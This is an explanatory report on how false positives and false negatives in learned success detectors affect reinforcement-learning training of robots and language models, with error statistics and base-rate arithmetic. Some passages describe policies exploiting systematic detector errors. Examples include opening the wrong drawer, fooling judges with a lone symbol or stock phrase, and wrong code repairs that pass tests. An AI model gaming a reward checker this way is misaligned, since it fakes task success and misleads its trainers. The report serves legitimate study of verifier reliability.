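# How false positives and false negatives in learned success detectors shape trained policies

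## What is a success detector, and in what two ways can it be wrong?

A success detector is a model or program that labels an attempt at a task a success or a failure. Researchers use them to train robots and language models by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries a task many times and adjusts its behavior based on a numerical reward after each try. The reward is usually 1 for an attempt labeled a success and 0 for one labeled a failure. People who train language models mostly call the detector a verifier or a judge, and roboticists often call it a reward classifier.

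A success detector can make two kinds of mistakes. It can accept a failed attempt, which is a false positive, or reject a successful one, which is a false negative. Both mistakes introduce an incorrect value into training.

The policy is the neural network being trained. It might turn camera images into a robot's next movement, or a question into the next word of an answer. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes one round of training for language models in four steps. The policy makes several attempts at the same task, the detector scores each one, the algorithm compares the scores, and an update makes the better-scoring attempts more probable and the others less so. The updated policy then makes new attempts. Robot training can follow the same loop, with movements in place of words. The detector's score is the only information in this loop about whether an attempt succeeded.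 One score often covers a whole attempt, so a false positive can give credit to every movement in a failed attempt, including the one that made it fail.

### Why engineers train detectors at all

For some tasks, it is easy to check success exactly. A simulator stores the position of every object, so *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) can require a simulated robot to open a drawer by at least 54 mm and read the distance directly. A real robot with only a camera has to estimate that distance from images. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (Lin, Baweja and Held, 2019) lists earlier workarounds: a motion sensor on a door handle, scales under the objects, tracking markers, and a second robot arm to hold the object in a known place. All of these cost time and money for each new task, and none suits rope, cloth or food very well. A person could watch every attempt instead,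 but that is expensive too. *FailBench* (2026), a benchmark of robot success detection, gives that expense as the reason for the recent turn to vision-language models, which take both images and text as input.

One common design is a small classifier for a single task. *PAKT* (2026) trains a separate classifier for each of four assembly jobs. Each classifier takes images from the robot's wrist camera and outputs a score between 0 and 1, and the reward is 1 when the score exceeds 0.85. The other common design asks a general model whether the robot succeeded. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on human labels to answer questions of the form "Did the robot successfully…?", hoping that one detector would cope with new wordings and camera views.

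In an example of the second design, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026, *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*) used the commercial model GPT-5.5 as the detector when training a real robot arm to close a drawer. The model receives the instruction, an image from the start of the attempt, a generated image of the finished task and one frame from the attempt itself, and it answers 1 for complete and 0 for incomplete. (The full reward adds a bonus for staying close to a generated video of the task.) Because the arm may block the camera's view at the end, Liu and colleagues choose the frame that most resembles the generated image of the finished task. If no frame resembles it closely enough, the attempt scores 0 without being sent to the model. A drawer that the robot closed in an unexpected way could therefore count as open.

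Language models need detectors even for questions as simple as "is this answer right?". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, points out that a program that compares strings of characters may reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2", although the two are equal. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system for mathematical reasoning, reports that it was hard to write rules for every format and changes the questions instead. Where the original answer had the form (*a* + √*b*)/*c*, the new question asks for *a* + *b* + *c*, which is always an integer. This works for competition problems but not for medical explanations or short stories, so trainers use a second language model to judge those.

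### Counting the errors

Take 1,000 attempts by some policy, of which 200 truly succeed. The numbers are invented but not outlandish.

| | Detector accepts | Detector rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly succeeded | 170 | 30 (false negatives) | 200 |
| Truly failed | 80 (false positives) | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

Seven quantities follow from this table, and most of the mathematics of detector errors uses them.

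| Quantity | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR) | share of true successes that the detector accepts | 170/200 = 85% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | share of true successes that it rejects; equals 1 − TPR | 30/200 = 15% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | share of true failures that it accepts | 80/800 = 10% |
| Base rate (*s*) | share of all attempts that truly succeed | 200/1,000 = 20% |
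| Acceptance rate (*q*) | share of all attempts that the detector accepts | 250/1,000 = 25% |
| Precision | share of accepted attempts that truly succeeded | 170/250 = 68% |
| Youden's index (*J*) | TPR − FPR | 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75 |

The false positive rate is a fraction of failed attempts, while the false negative rate is a fraction of successful ones. The false positive rate here is lower, yet there are 80 false positives and only 30 false negatives, because failures outnumber successes four to one. TPR and FPR describe the detector on a given mix of attempts, while the base rate describes the policy and should rise as training goes on. Precision depends on all three, and it falls when success is rare.

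The acceptance rate also mixes the two. Accepted attempts are either true successes, which make up *s* × TPR of the total, or false positives, which make up (1 − *s*) × FPR. Adding these and collecting terms gives

$$q = \text{FPR} + J \cdot s$$

or 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.25 in the example. So *J* is the rate at which the acceptance rate climbs as true success climbs. It is also the gap in average reward between a success and a failure: a true success earns 0.85 on average here and a true failure 0.10. With *J* = 1 the detector is perfect. At *J* = 0 it accepts successes and failures equally often and its verdict carries no information, and below zero, as Rad and colleagues note, the reward is misleading, since failures then earn more than successes.

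A small test by Liu and colleagues shows how much *J* can vary with the position of the robot's arm. They collected images of a robot closing a tap in which the arm was far from where an expert's arm would be. The vision-language model labelled 20% of the successes and 80% of the failures correctly. TPR and FPR were therefore both 20% and *J* was 0, so labelling images "success" at random 20% of the time would have worked as well. On images with the arm near the expert's position, the same model labelled every image correctly and *J* was 1.

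### Two ways of using a verdict

Group-relative training scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the best-known version, GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each question, the policy writes a group of answers, and each answer $i$ gets an "advantage" based on how its reward $r_i$ compares with the group's rewards.

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

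where the mean and standard deviation run over the group. The update then raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest, in proportion to its size. This is a policy-gradient method, meaning that it adjusts the network's parameters directly in the direction that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Suppose the detector accepts two attempts out of eight. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each accepted attempt gets +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. With rewards of 0 and 1, as *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives, these values are always $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, where *p* is the accepted share of the group. The rarer verdict thus carries more weight per attempt. A single acceptance among eight gets +2.65, and a single rejection among eight gets −2.65.

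When all verdicts in a group agree, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, logged 800 groups of four while training a model on school mathematics problems. Verdicts were uniform in 69% of the groups, and in most of those every attempt was judged wrong. If the chance of acceptance were *p* on every problem, the expected share of uniform groups of size *G* would be $p^G + (1-p)^G$, which is 32% for *p* = 0.25 and *G* = 4. The real share was higher because the model nearly always fails some problems and nearly always solves others. *DAPO* discards uniform groups and samples more until the batch contains only mixed ones. A detector error can turn a uniform group into a mixed one. If all eight attempts at a task fail and the detector accepts one, that attempt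 gets an advantage of +2.65, and everything the policy learns from the task comes from the mistake.

Filtered imitation is simpler because it just trains the policy to copy the accepted attempts. In language-model training, the same idea is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The policy makes 20 attempts, the successful ones join a growing training set alongside some expert demonstrations, the policy trains on that set for 500 steps, and the cycle runs 20 times. That procedure filters attempts by whether the robot reached the goal, but a learned detector can do the filtering instead. In *GE-Sim 2.0* (2026), the attempts happen inside a video model that simulates the robot's surroundings, and a learned judge keeps those that score above a threshold. Adding them to the original data raised real-world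 success at pulling out a plug from 45% to 65%. *Self-Improving Loops for Visual Robotic Planning* (2025) used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the filter and still got improvement from round to round, whereas keeping every attempt gave only marginal gains.

Group-relative training pushes the policy away from a false negative whenever the detector accepted another attempt in the group, whereas filtered imitation only drops it, so the policy loses an example. Both methods make the policy more likely to repeat a false positive. Filtered imitation copies it as if it were a real success, and if the training set accumulates, it stays there for all later rounds. With the thousand attempts above, 80 of the 250 examples in the set, or 32%, would be failures.

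### Random and systematic errors

Suppose two detectors agree on the successes and each accept 80 of the 800 failures. The first accepts 80 failures as if at random. The second accepts the 80 attempts in which the robot opened the wrong drawer and rejects all other failures. Every figure in the two tables is the same for both detectors, but a policy can learn to exploit the second detector's errors by opening the wrong drawer, while it can't learn to exploit the first detector's errors.

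*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the attempt truly succeeded, and systematic if it also depends on some other property of the task or the attempt. Experimenters usually imitate random errors by flipping verdicts with a fixed probability. For systematic errors, the paper's arithmetic experiments use detectors that reject right answers containing a certain formatting mark, reject right answers written in English, accept wrong answers close to the correct number, or accept anything that contains a chosen word.

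The drawer example is realistic. Luo and colleagues asked a robot to open the middle drawer of three and scored its attempts with Robometer, a general reward model for robot videos. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But when the failure was an attempt that had opened the upper drawer, the success scored higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The overall figure was high because most failures were attempts that made almost no progress, and those are easy to score low.

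Random errors keep the same TPR and FPR as the policy changes, but with systematic errors these rates can change. Suppose training leads the policy to open the wrong drawer in 400 of its 800 failures instead of 80. The second detector's false positive rate then rises from 10% to 50%, even though the detector is the same. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Many systematic errors are not exploitable. For example, if a detector makes mistakes under one camera angle and the policy can't control the camera, the policy can't learn to trigger those mistakes. Mistakes that occur when the arm blocks the view may be exploitable, because the policy controls the arm.

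### What counts as success

All of these rates depend on how the designer defines success. A language model may reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Accepting that attempt is correct if the designer wants only right answers, but it is a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning, as Gupta and Joshi observe. Suppose the thousand attempts were answers to mathematics problems, and 40 of the 170 correctly accepted ones rested on bad reasoning. Under the stricter definition there are 160 successes, of which the detector accepts 130, and 840 failures, of which it accepts 120. With the same detector and the same attempts, precision drops from 68% to 52% and the false positive rate rises from 10% to about 14%.

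Robot tasks have the same problem. Somebody chose the 54 mm threshold in the drawer task. Luo and colleagues treat an attempt as a success even if the robot opens both the correct drawer and the one above it, so they count the openings of the other drawer separately. Definitions also differ in when the success must occur. For robot manipulation, Du and colleagues compare the first and last clips of an attempt, so an attempt fails if the robot inserts a gear and then knocks it out again. For their simulated household tasks, one successful clip anywhere in the attempt is enough. Human raters sometimes disagreed about the same recording, and a majority vote settled the label.

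The oracle reward is the average reward a policy would get from a detector that always applied the designer's definition of success correctly. It measures how good the policy really is, and it can diverge from the reward the policy trains on. Computing it requires a simulator, an exact answer or careful human labels, which is why many controlled experiments on detector errors use arithmetic or simulated robots.

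Any imperfect detector will make at least one of the two errors, so Lin and colleagues asked in 2019 which one harms learning more. They expected false positives to be worse, because a false positive draws the policy back to a state in which the task is not done, while a policy trained with false negatives can still learn from the successes that are rewarded. The two errors might also differ in the kind of harm they do, with one only slowing the policy down and the other teaching it to do something else.

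## How often do real detectors err, and in which direction?

Most errors made by programs that check mathematical answers are false negatives, while most errors made by unit tests and language model judges are false positives. Robot detectors make plenty of both. There are exceptions to all of these tendencies, and the same detector can make mostly false positives on one test set and mostly false negatives on another.

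Comparing detectors takes some arithmetic, because few benchmarks report the false positive rate and the false negative rate side by side. Robotics papers often report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected. It is a rescaled version of Youden's index:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{TPR} + (1 - \text{FPR})}{2} = \frac{1 + J}{2}$$

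A balanced accuracy of 0.75 therefore means *J* = 0.5, but it does not show whether the errors are false positives or false negatives. A detector that accepts every success and half of the failures scores 0.75, and so does one that rejects every failure and half of the successes.

Plain accuracy can mislead when most of the test attempts are failures. RoboFAC-7B, a model fine-tuned to spot robot failures, has a published accuracy of 80.6%, but 79.7% of the attempts in that test set are failures. *FailBench* tested it on a balanced sample from the same source, where it rejected all 30 failures but also 28 of the 30 successes. Its false negative rate there was 93% and its *J* was 0.07, so it did hardly better than a program that always answers "failure".

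### Robots

In the late 2010s, a typical success detector for robots was a small classifier trained on pictures of the finished task. VICE (2018) used the situations the policy was currently reaching as examples of failure, which made it harder for the policy to settle on something that only looked finished. In a 2019 follow-up, the robot showed a person some of its own images, and the person labeled each as a success or a failure.

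Later detectors relied on large pretrained models. Some converted the video and the instruction into two lists of numbers and rewarded the agent when the lists were similar. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested this approach in three game-like environments. They took videos that matched their instructions and broke the match by reversing the video, negating the instruction, swapping the order of two subtasks or cutting one of them off. The similarity scores stayed high, so this kind of detector is prone to false positives.

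Asking a model a direct question, as Du and colleagues did, produces errors in both directions. *RoboReward* (2026) has examples of both from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics. When the instruction was to pull a drawer out, the model gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. Models also differ in which error they tend to make on the same recordings. When *Robometer* (2026) compared detectors on attempts by a Franka robot arm, GPT-5-mini accepted many failed and half-finished attempts, while a robot reward model called VLAC rejected many successes.

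*FailBench* has the widest coverage, with 13 detectors and 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. The best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77 (*J* = 0.54). Scores varied a lot with the visual evidence needed to judge success. Detectors did well when success depended on which object had moved, but none exceeded a balanced accuracy of 0.60 (*J* = 0.20) on assembly tasks, where success depends on whether parts are properly in contact.

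One of the benchmark's sources contains only failures, from 30 scripted kitchen attempts. RoboFAC-7B, which rejects nearly everything, rejected all 30. RoboReward-8B accepted all 30, and Gemini 3 Flash accepted 18 in one evaluation and 13 in another. Elsewhere in the benchmark, however, RoboReward-8B's mistakes overlap heavily with those of RoboFAC-7B, so most of them are probably rejected successes, and the kitchen result doesn't show that RoboReward-8B is lenient overall.

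The *FailBench* team also read the reasoning that one model, Gemma-4-31B, wrote before its verdicts. The model often mentioned the doubtful detail and then answered "success" anyway. In one recording, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, but the model's reasoning describes an apple visible inside the bowl. The team followed no fixed protocol and looked at a small share of the errors, so this is only suggestive evidence of a general lean towards accepting. More reasoning doesn't seem to fix the problem, since wrong verdicts came with longer reasoning than right ones (1,868 characters against 1,464 on average).

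Newer models do better on some robots, but the gains do not carry over everywhere. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) tests an open detector of the same name alongside the current commercial models. The first test set has 268 attempts on the SO-101, a low-cost arm that also appears in RoboJev's training data. The second has 459 attempts from laboratories and robots absent from that data.

| Detector | SO-101: balanced accuracy | *J* | Other labs and robots: balanced accuracy | *J* |
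|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev-27B | 95.2% | 0.90 | 78.2% | 0.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 0.87 | 77.8% | 0.56 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 0.86 | 79.1% | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 0.84 | 73.9% | 0.48 |

The commercial models were given four images per attempt and RoboJev at least ten, so the rows are not strictly comparable. *J* falls by about a third or more for all four detectors on the second set. Chen does not give separate error rates, but notes that RoboJev's estimated probabilities of success were often too low on the unfamiliar robots, which suggests false negatives. These figures cover only attempts with a clear outcome. When a person labelled 200 recordings from public robot datasets for a third test, 65 were too ambiguous to judge.

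### Web and computer-use agents

*AgentRewardBench* (2025) compares automatic verdicts on web agents' attempts at browser tasks with labels from human experts. No language-model judge exceeded 70% precision, so at least 30% of the attempts each judge accepted had failed. The web benchmarks' own rule-based checks erred the other way, accepting only 55.9% of true successes (a false negative rate of 44%).

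A later test on the same data found a model judge that behaves more like the rules. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) reports these results for the rules and for a judge built on OpenAI's o4-mini:

| Set of tasks | Rules: precision | Rules: TPR | o4-mini judge: precision | o4-mini judge: TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 25.0% | 12.5% | 100.0% | 25.0% |
| VisualWebArena | 85.2% | 58.2% | 74.5% | 51.9% |
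| WebArena | 79.0% | 53.8% | 81.2% | 58.0% |
| WorkArena | 100.0% | 91.9% | 100.0% | 54.1% |
| WorkArena++ | 83.3% | 38.5% | 90.0% | 17.3% |

The rules for WorkArena miss 8% of the successes and the rules for AssistantBench miss 88%, so a single error rate for "rule-based checks" is of little use. The o4-mini judge rejects more than four out of five successes on WorkArena++. The false negative rates can be calculated from the table, but the false positive rates cannot, because precision doesn't determine what share of failures a detector accepts unless we also know how common failures were.

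The human labels contain errors too. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an expert rechecked 30 attempts labeled as successes in *AgentRewardBench* and judged 8 to be failures. In one, the task was to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose one with a phone screenshot. With only 30 attempts, the true error rate among labeled successes could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 44%. If it is near the middle of that range, some of the "false negatives" of strict judges are correct rejections of attempts that the first annotators wrongly accepted.

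### Language models

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured three widely used programs for checking mathematical answers. They took 1,000 questions from each of four training datasets, collected two answers per question from several models and had GPT-4o decide which answers matched the reference. GPT-4o agreed closely with human annotators on a sample. When the programs checked answers from a strong reasoning model, at most 1% of the answers each one accepted were wrong. Averaged over the four datasets, the programs rejected between 7% and 14% of the correct answers. One of these was 45° where the reference was π/4. On a set of general science questions, where answers vary more in form, the programs rejected 42% to 65% of the correct answers.

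Many of these errors come from formatting rather than mathematics. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or a line break, so every rejection is a false negative. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Spacing and punctuation caused 93% of the failures under the default setting of Math-Verify, a popular library, and two of the library's settings disagreed on half of the rewrites. These percentages are not false negative rates for training, because real models do not produce all these variants equally often.

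Xin also found a false positive. One checker treats numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct answer was 10,000 or more. It rejected every such answer when the correct answer was smaller.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, had two language models re-examine them, and found that 38.5% were correct. This frequently quoted figure is the share of rejected answers that were correct, not the false negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that were rejected. In the earlier example of a thousand attempts, 4% of rejected answers were correct, while the false negative rate was 15%. Converting the 38.5% into a false negative rate would require knowing how many correct answers the checker accepted.

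Unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones, have the opposite weakness: they accept wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which measured success rates on the coding benchmark HumanEval fell by as much as 28.9% when the number of tests was increased 80-fold. On another benchmark, MBPP, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that a longer suite rejected. Inspection showed that only about half of those programs were wrong, so the longer suite also produced false negatives. Deliberate attacks reveal more false positives. On 28.5% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks for repairs to real software, an automated attacker found a repair that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests.

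Language-model judges usually err toward accepting wrong answers. The survey's figures for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, allow a direct comparison with a rule-based checker. The table also includes the two best-documented exceptions.

| Detector | Tested on | FPR | FNR | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model judge | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
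| AceMath-7B-RM (reward model) | Correct answers and artificially corrupted ones | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| RoboFAC-7B (robot detector) | 30 successes and 30 failures | 0% | 93.3% | 0.07 |

AceMath-7B-RM and the judge have a similar *J*, but one rejects two in five correct answers and the other accepts one in three wrong answers.

A judge's false positive rate also depends heavily on whether someone is trying to fool it. Gupta and Joshi report tests in which the "answer" was a single symbol or a stock phrase used to open a solution. Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these on average, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. These tests don't show what happens when a policy finds such an answer by itself during training.

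### What sets the direction

Even among fixed rules, the direction of error depends largely on what the detector compares an attempt with. An answer checker that compares answers with a single reference produces false negatives, because it rejects correct answers in forms its programmers did not foresee. A test suite produces false positives when code has faults that nobody wrote a test for. Even a formal proof checker such as Lean can let through a false positive. It guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but if someone mistranslated the problem into that statement, the proof may solve a different problem. A wrong answer key causes both kinds of error, because the checker rejects the right answer and accepts the wrong one that matches the key. Gupta and Joshi cite a sample of database-query tasks in which 62% had annotation errors.

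How a detector is built can also reverse the direction in which it usually errs. In one audit covered by the survey, a language model wrote extra unit tests to close loopholes, but in 61.9% of cases the new tests were defective and rejected the known correct solution. Design choices also affect which way model judges err, as the strict o4-mini judge shows. *VLAW* (2026), which trains robots partly inside a learned simulator, fine-tuned a small vision-language model that accepted too many failures when asked for a plain yes or no. Counting an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 sharply reduced false positives.

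A trained detector's errors also depend on the failures in its training data. Real failures are scarce in many robot datasets, so developers make artificial ones. Chen cut successful recordings short and paired others with the wrong instruction, then labelled both kinds as failures. As Chen points out, a shortened recording may still satisfy a brief instruction, in which case the detector learns to reject a success. Similarly, VICE treats whatever the policy is currently doing as failure, so once the policy becomes good, its successes become negative examples.

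The specialised robot detectors in *FailBench* may have done so poorly because they were trained on failures from a narrow source. All five scored below the general-purpose models they were fine-tuned from, although two did so by less than half a percentage point. Guardian, the best of the five, beat its starting model on the two datasets from its own developers but scored four points below it on the other eleven. The comparison shows that fine-tuning hurt these models outside their developers' own datasets, but it does not show which part of the training data was responsible.

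AceMath-7B-RM had a 2.0% false positive rate on artificially corrupted answers. If those answers were more obviously wrong than a policy's own mistakes, the rate in training would be higher.

### Error rates move with the policy

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested this directly for language models. They had 15 models answer 2,347 mathematics problems, and also questions on general knowledge and logic, then had the same models judge the answers without seeing a reference answer. To measure how well the judges reject wrong answers, they used only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once, so that the strong models' mistakes did not all come from harder problems.

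Stronger models wrote wrong answers that were much harder to detect. When judging mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. *J* cannot exceed one minus this false positive rate, so its upper bound fell from 0.68 to 0.17. Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that weak models contradict themselves or make visible slips, while strong models tend to make one early error and then reason consistently from it.

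False negatives were more common on harder problems. Gupta and Joshi found that judges rejected 49.0% of the correct answers in the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest quarter. Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare results, so they reject a correct answer when their own is wrong. On the hard problems, the judge's own solution was wrong in 39.1% of the false negatives. A policy that starts to solve harder problems will therefore have more of its successes rejected. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern for rule-based checkers, which accepted a smaller share of the correct answers from strong reasoning models than from weaker ones.

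Medicine has a name for this, the spectrum effect. The sensitivity of a diagnostic test (its TPR) and its specificity (1 − FPR) are often treated as fixed properties of the test, but they vary with the patients. Suppose a test detects 95% of advanced cases of a disease and 50% of early ones. In a hospital where 80% of the sick patients have advanced disease, its sensitivity is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%. In a screening programme where only 20% do, it is 59%. A change in how many people are sick would not have this effect by itself. What matters is the mix of cases among the sick and, for specificity, the mix of conditions among the healthy. The false positive rate of a success detector is an average of the same kind:

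$$\text{FPR} = \sum_k w_k \cdot \text{FPR}_k$$

where $w_k$ is the share of failures that are of type *k* and $\text{FPR}_k$ is the share of that type that the detector accepts. As a policy improves, its crude failures disappear first and the weight moves to near misses.

This also helps to explain a result that seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues. Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, trained models to pick the one correct program from a list of two to five, using programs from weak models. When the programs came from stronger models instead, accuracy fell by only 4.85% on average. But in both test sets the wrong programs passed at most half of their unit tests, so the strong models' mistakes were no closer to correct than the weak models' mistakes. When the wrong programs came from weak models but passed 70% to 90% of their tests, accuracy fell by 14.2%. It seems to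 be the closeness of the failures that matters, more than the strength of the model that wrote them. (Picking from a list is also an easier job than accepting or rejecting a single program, because the detector knows that exactly one is right.)

Most of this evidence compares different models rather than following one model through training, and the few measurements taken during training are mixed. Xu and colleagues re-examined the answers a policy wrote while training on difficult mathematics problems and found that about 20% of all answers were false negatives. The share of problems with at least one false negative rose to around half by the end, but that share is cumulative, so it could not fall. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which a weak judge graded medical answers. Among the criteria it newly credited, the share that the answers did not actually meet grew from 39% to 65%. There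 was no such trend with a strong judge, and in a run on leaky unit tests the false positives did not grow over 800 steps.

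## What does a "success" verdict mean when success is rare?

Even if a detector's error rates never changed, its verdicts would mean different things at different stages of training. An acceptance is almost certainly correct when the policy usually solves the task, but it is probably a mistake when the policy almost never does. Doctors face the same problem when they test for a rare disease, and their method for deciding how much to trust a result also works for success detectors.

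### Bayes' rule in odds

The calculation is easiest with odds, the ratio of successes to failures. A policy that succeeds in 20% of its attempts has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. Dividing the share of accepted successes, *s* × TPR, by the share of false positives, (1 − *s*) × FPR, gives the odds that an accepted attempt really succeeded:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

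The last factor is the likelihood ratio of an acceptance. A rejection instead multiplies the odds by FNR/(1 − FPR). Both updates follow from Bayes' theorem, which *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019) explains for medical tests. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves the same rule for programs that check the output of AI systems.

*Likelihood ratios*, a tutorial for clinicians, uses glaucoma as an example. About 2.5% of people over 40 in southern India have its most common form. Suppose a test for it has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05. A positive result then multiplies the odds of disease by 18, from 0.026 to 0.46, which is a probability of 32%. About two out of three people who test positive do not have the disease, even though the test is fairly good.

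For a success detector with the same error rates, an acceptance multiplies the odds of success by 18, and a rejection divides them by 9.5.

| Base rate | Odds before | Odds after acceptance | Precision | Share of rejected attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 1,782 | 99.9% | 91.2% |
| 90% | 9 | 162 | 99.4% | 48.6% |
| 50% | 1 | 18 | 94.7% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 2 | 66.7% | 1.2% |
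| 1% | 0.010 | 0.18 | 15.4% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | 0.018 | 1.8% | 0.01% |

When the policy succeeds 1% of the time, 10,000 attempts contain 100 successes, of which the detector accepts 90, and 9,900 failures, of which it accepts 495. Only 90 of the 585 accepted attempts are real successes. When the policy succeeds 90% of the time, about half of the attempts the same detector rejects are successes.

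When success is rare, lowering the false positive rate improves precision much more than lowering the false negative rate. At a base rate of 1%, catching every success would raise the detector's precision from 15.4% to 16.8%, while halving its false positive rate would raise it to 26.7%. A stricter threshold usually lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate. When success is common, the reliability of a rejection depends mainly on the false negative rate. At a base rate of 90%, halving that rate cuts the share of successes among rejected attempts from 49% to 32%, while halving the false positive rate barely changes it.

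*HALLMARK* (2026) reports low precision at a low base rate in programs that flag invented citations. If 2% of citations are invented, only about 16% of the flags from the best independent program, Gemini 2.5 Pro, are correct. Varying the base rate between 1% and 5% left the ranking of the programs almost unchanged, as the formula predicts, because the detector with the higher likelihood ratio has the higher precision at every base rate. The precision itself still depends on the base rate.

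### Hard and easy tasks under one detector

A policy usually trains on many tasks at once, so one detector classifies attempts at tasks with different base rates of success. Suppose the policy makes 2,000 attempts at each of three groups of tasks, and the detector has the same error rates on all three.

| Tasks | Accepted successes | Accepted failures | Rejected successes | Rejected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
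| Hard (base rate 1%) | 18 | 99 | 2 | 1,881 |
| Medium (50%) | 900 | 50 | 100 | 950 |
| Easy (90%) | 1,620 | 10 | 180 | 190 |

Overall precision is 94%, but on the hard tasks 85% of the accepted attempts are failures, so most of the reward there goes to failed attempts. Those tasks also produce 62% of all the false positives. The easy tasks produce 64% of the false negatives, and about half of the attempts rejected on them had succeeded.

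Group-relative training compares attempts at the same task, so detector errors can still distort training on hard tasks despite the good overall figure. If the detector's errors are independent, it has a 34% chance of accepting at least one attempt in a group of eight failures, and a 56% chance in a group of 16. On an easy task where all eight attempts succeed, it has a 57% chance of rejecting at least one. With a perfect detector, none of these groups would have changed the policy.

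Making more attempts at a hard task does not raise precision, because false positives grow in the same proportion as real successes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) considers systems that generate many answers and submit one that the verifier accepted. It shows that if the error rates are fixed, the chance that the submitted answer is correct approaches the verifier's precision on that task and can't exceed it.

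### Precision on real problems

The clearest measurements come from programming. In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) had language models write programs for 1,253 competition problems and compared the verdicts of several test suites with official verdicts. TACO is an older dataset of problems with tests, and HardTests is the one they created. The table gives precision by problem difficulty.

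| Tests | Author of the programs | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 96.4% | 76.0% | 53.8% | 17.8% |
| TACO | GPT-4o | 99.8% | 97.0% | 90.9% | 63.3% |
| HardTests | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 95.2% | 95.0% | 70.8% | 55.9% |

When the TACO tests accept a program from the smaller model, the program is nearly always correct on the easiest problems but wrong more than four times out of five on the hardest. Precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct, would fall like this as success became rarer, even if the tests' error rates stayed constant. The tests may also be more lenient on hard problems, where a program that gives the right answers too slowly should fail but can pass because the test inputs are small. Precision alone can't separate these two causes.

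We can still compare the two test suites, because both judged the same programs, so the odds before the verdict cancel out. On the hardest problems, the odds that an accepted program is correct are 0.22 with TACO and 1.27 with HardTests, so the likelihood ratio of HardTests is about six times that of TACO. The two suites accept similar shares of correct programs on these problems (90% and 95%), so almost all of the difference comes from false positives.

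Base rates also reconcile two findings about the coding benchmark HumanEval. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that programs that pass the tests are more often wrong when a weaker model wrote them. Iyengar found that the tests accept a larger share of the wrong programs when a stronger model wrote them, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues measured wrongly accepted programs as a share of all accepted programs, while Iyengar measured them as a share of all wrong programs. Suppose the weak model solves 10% of the problems and the strong one 90%, and the tests accept every correct program. At Iyengar's two rates, 88% of the weak model's accepted programs are correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's. The strong model's wrong programs pass far more often, but it writes so few of them that its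 accepted programs are still more reliable.

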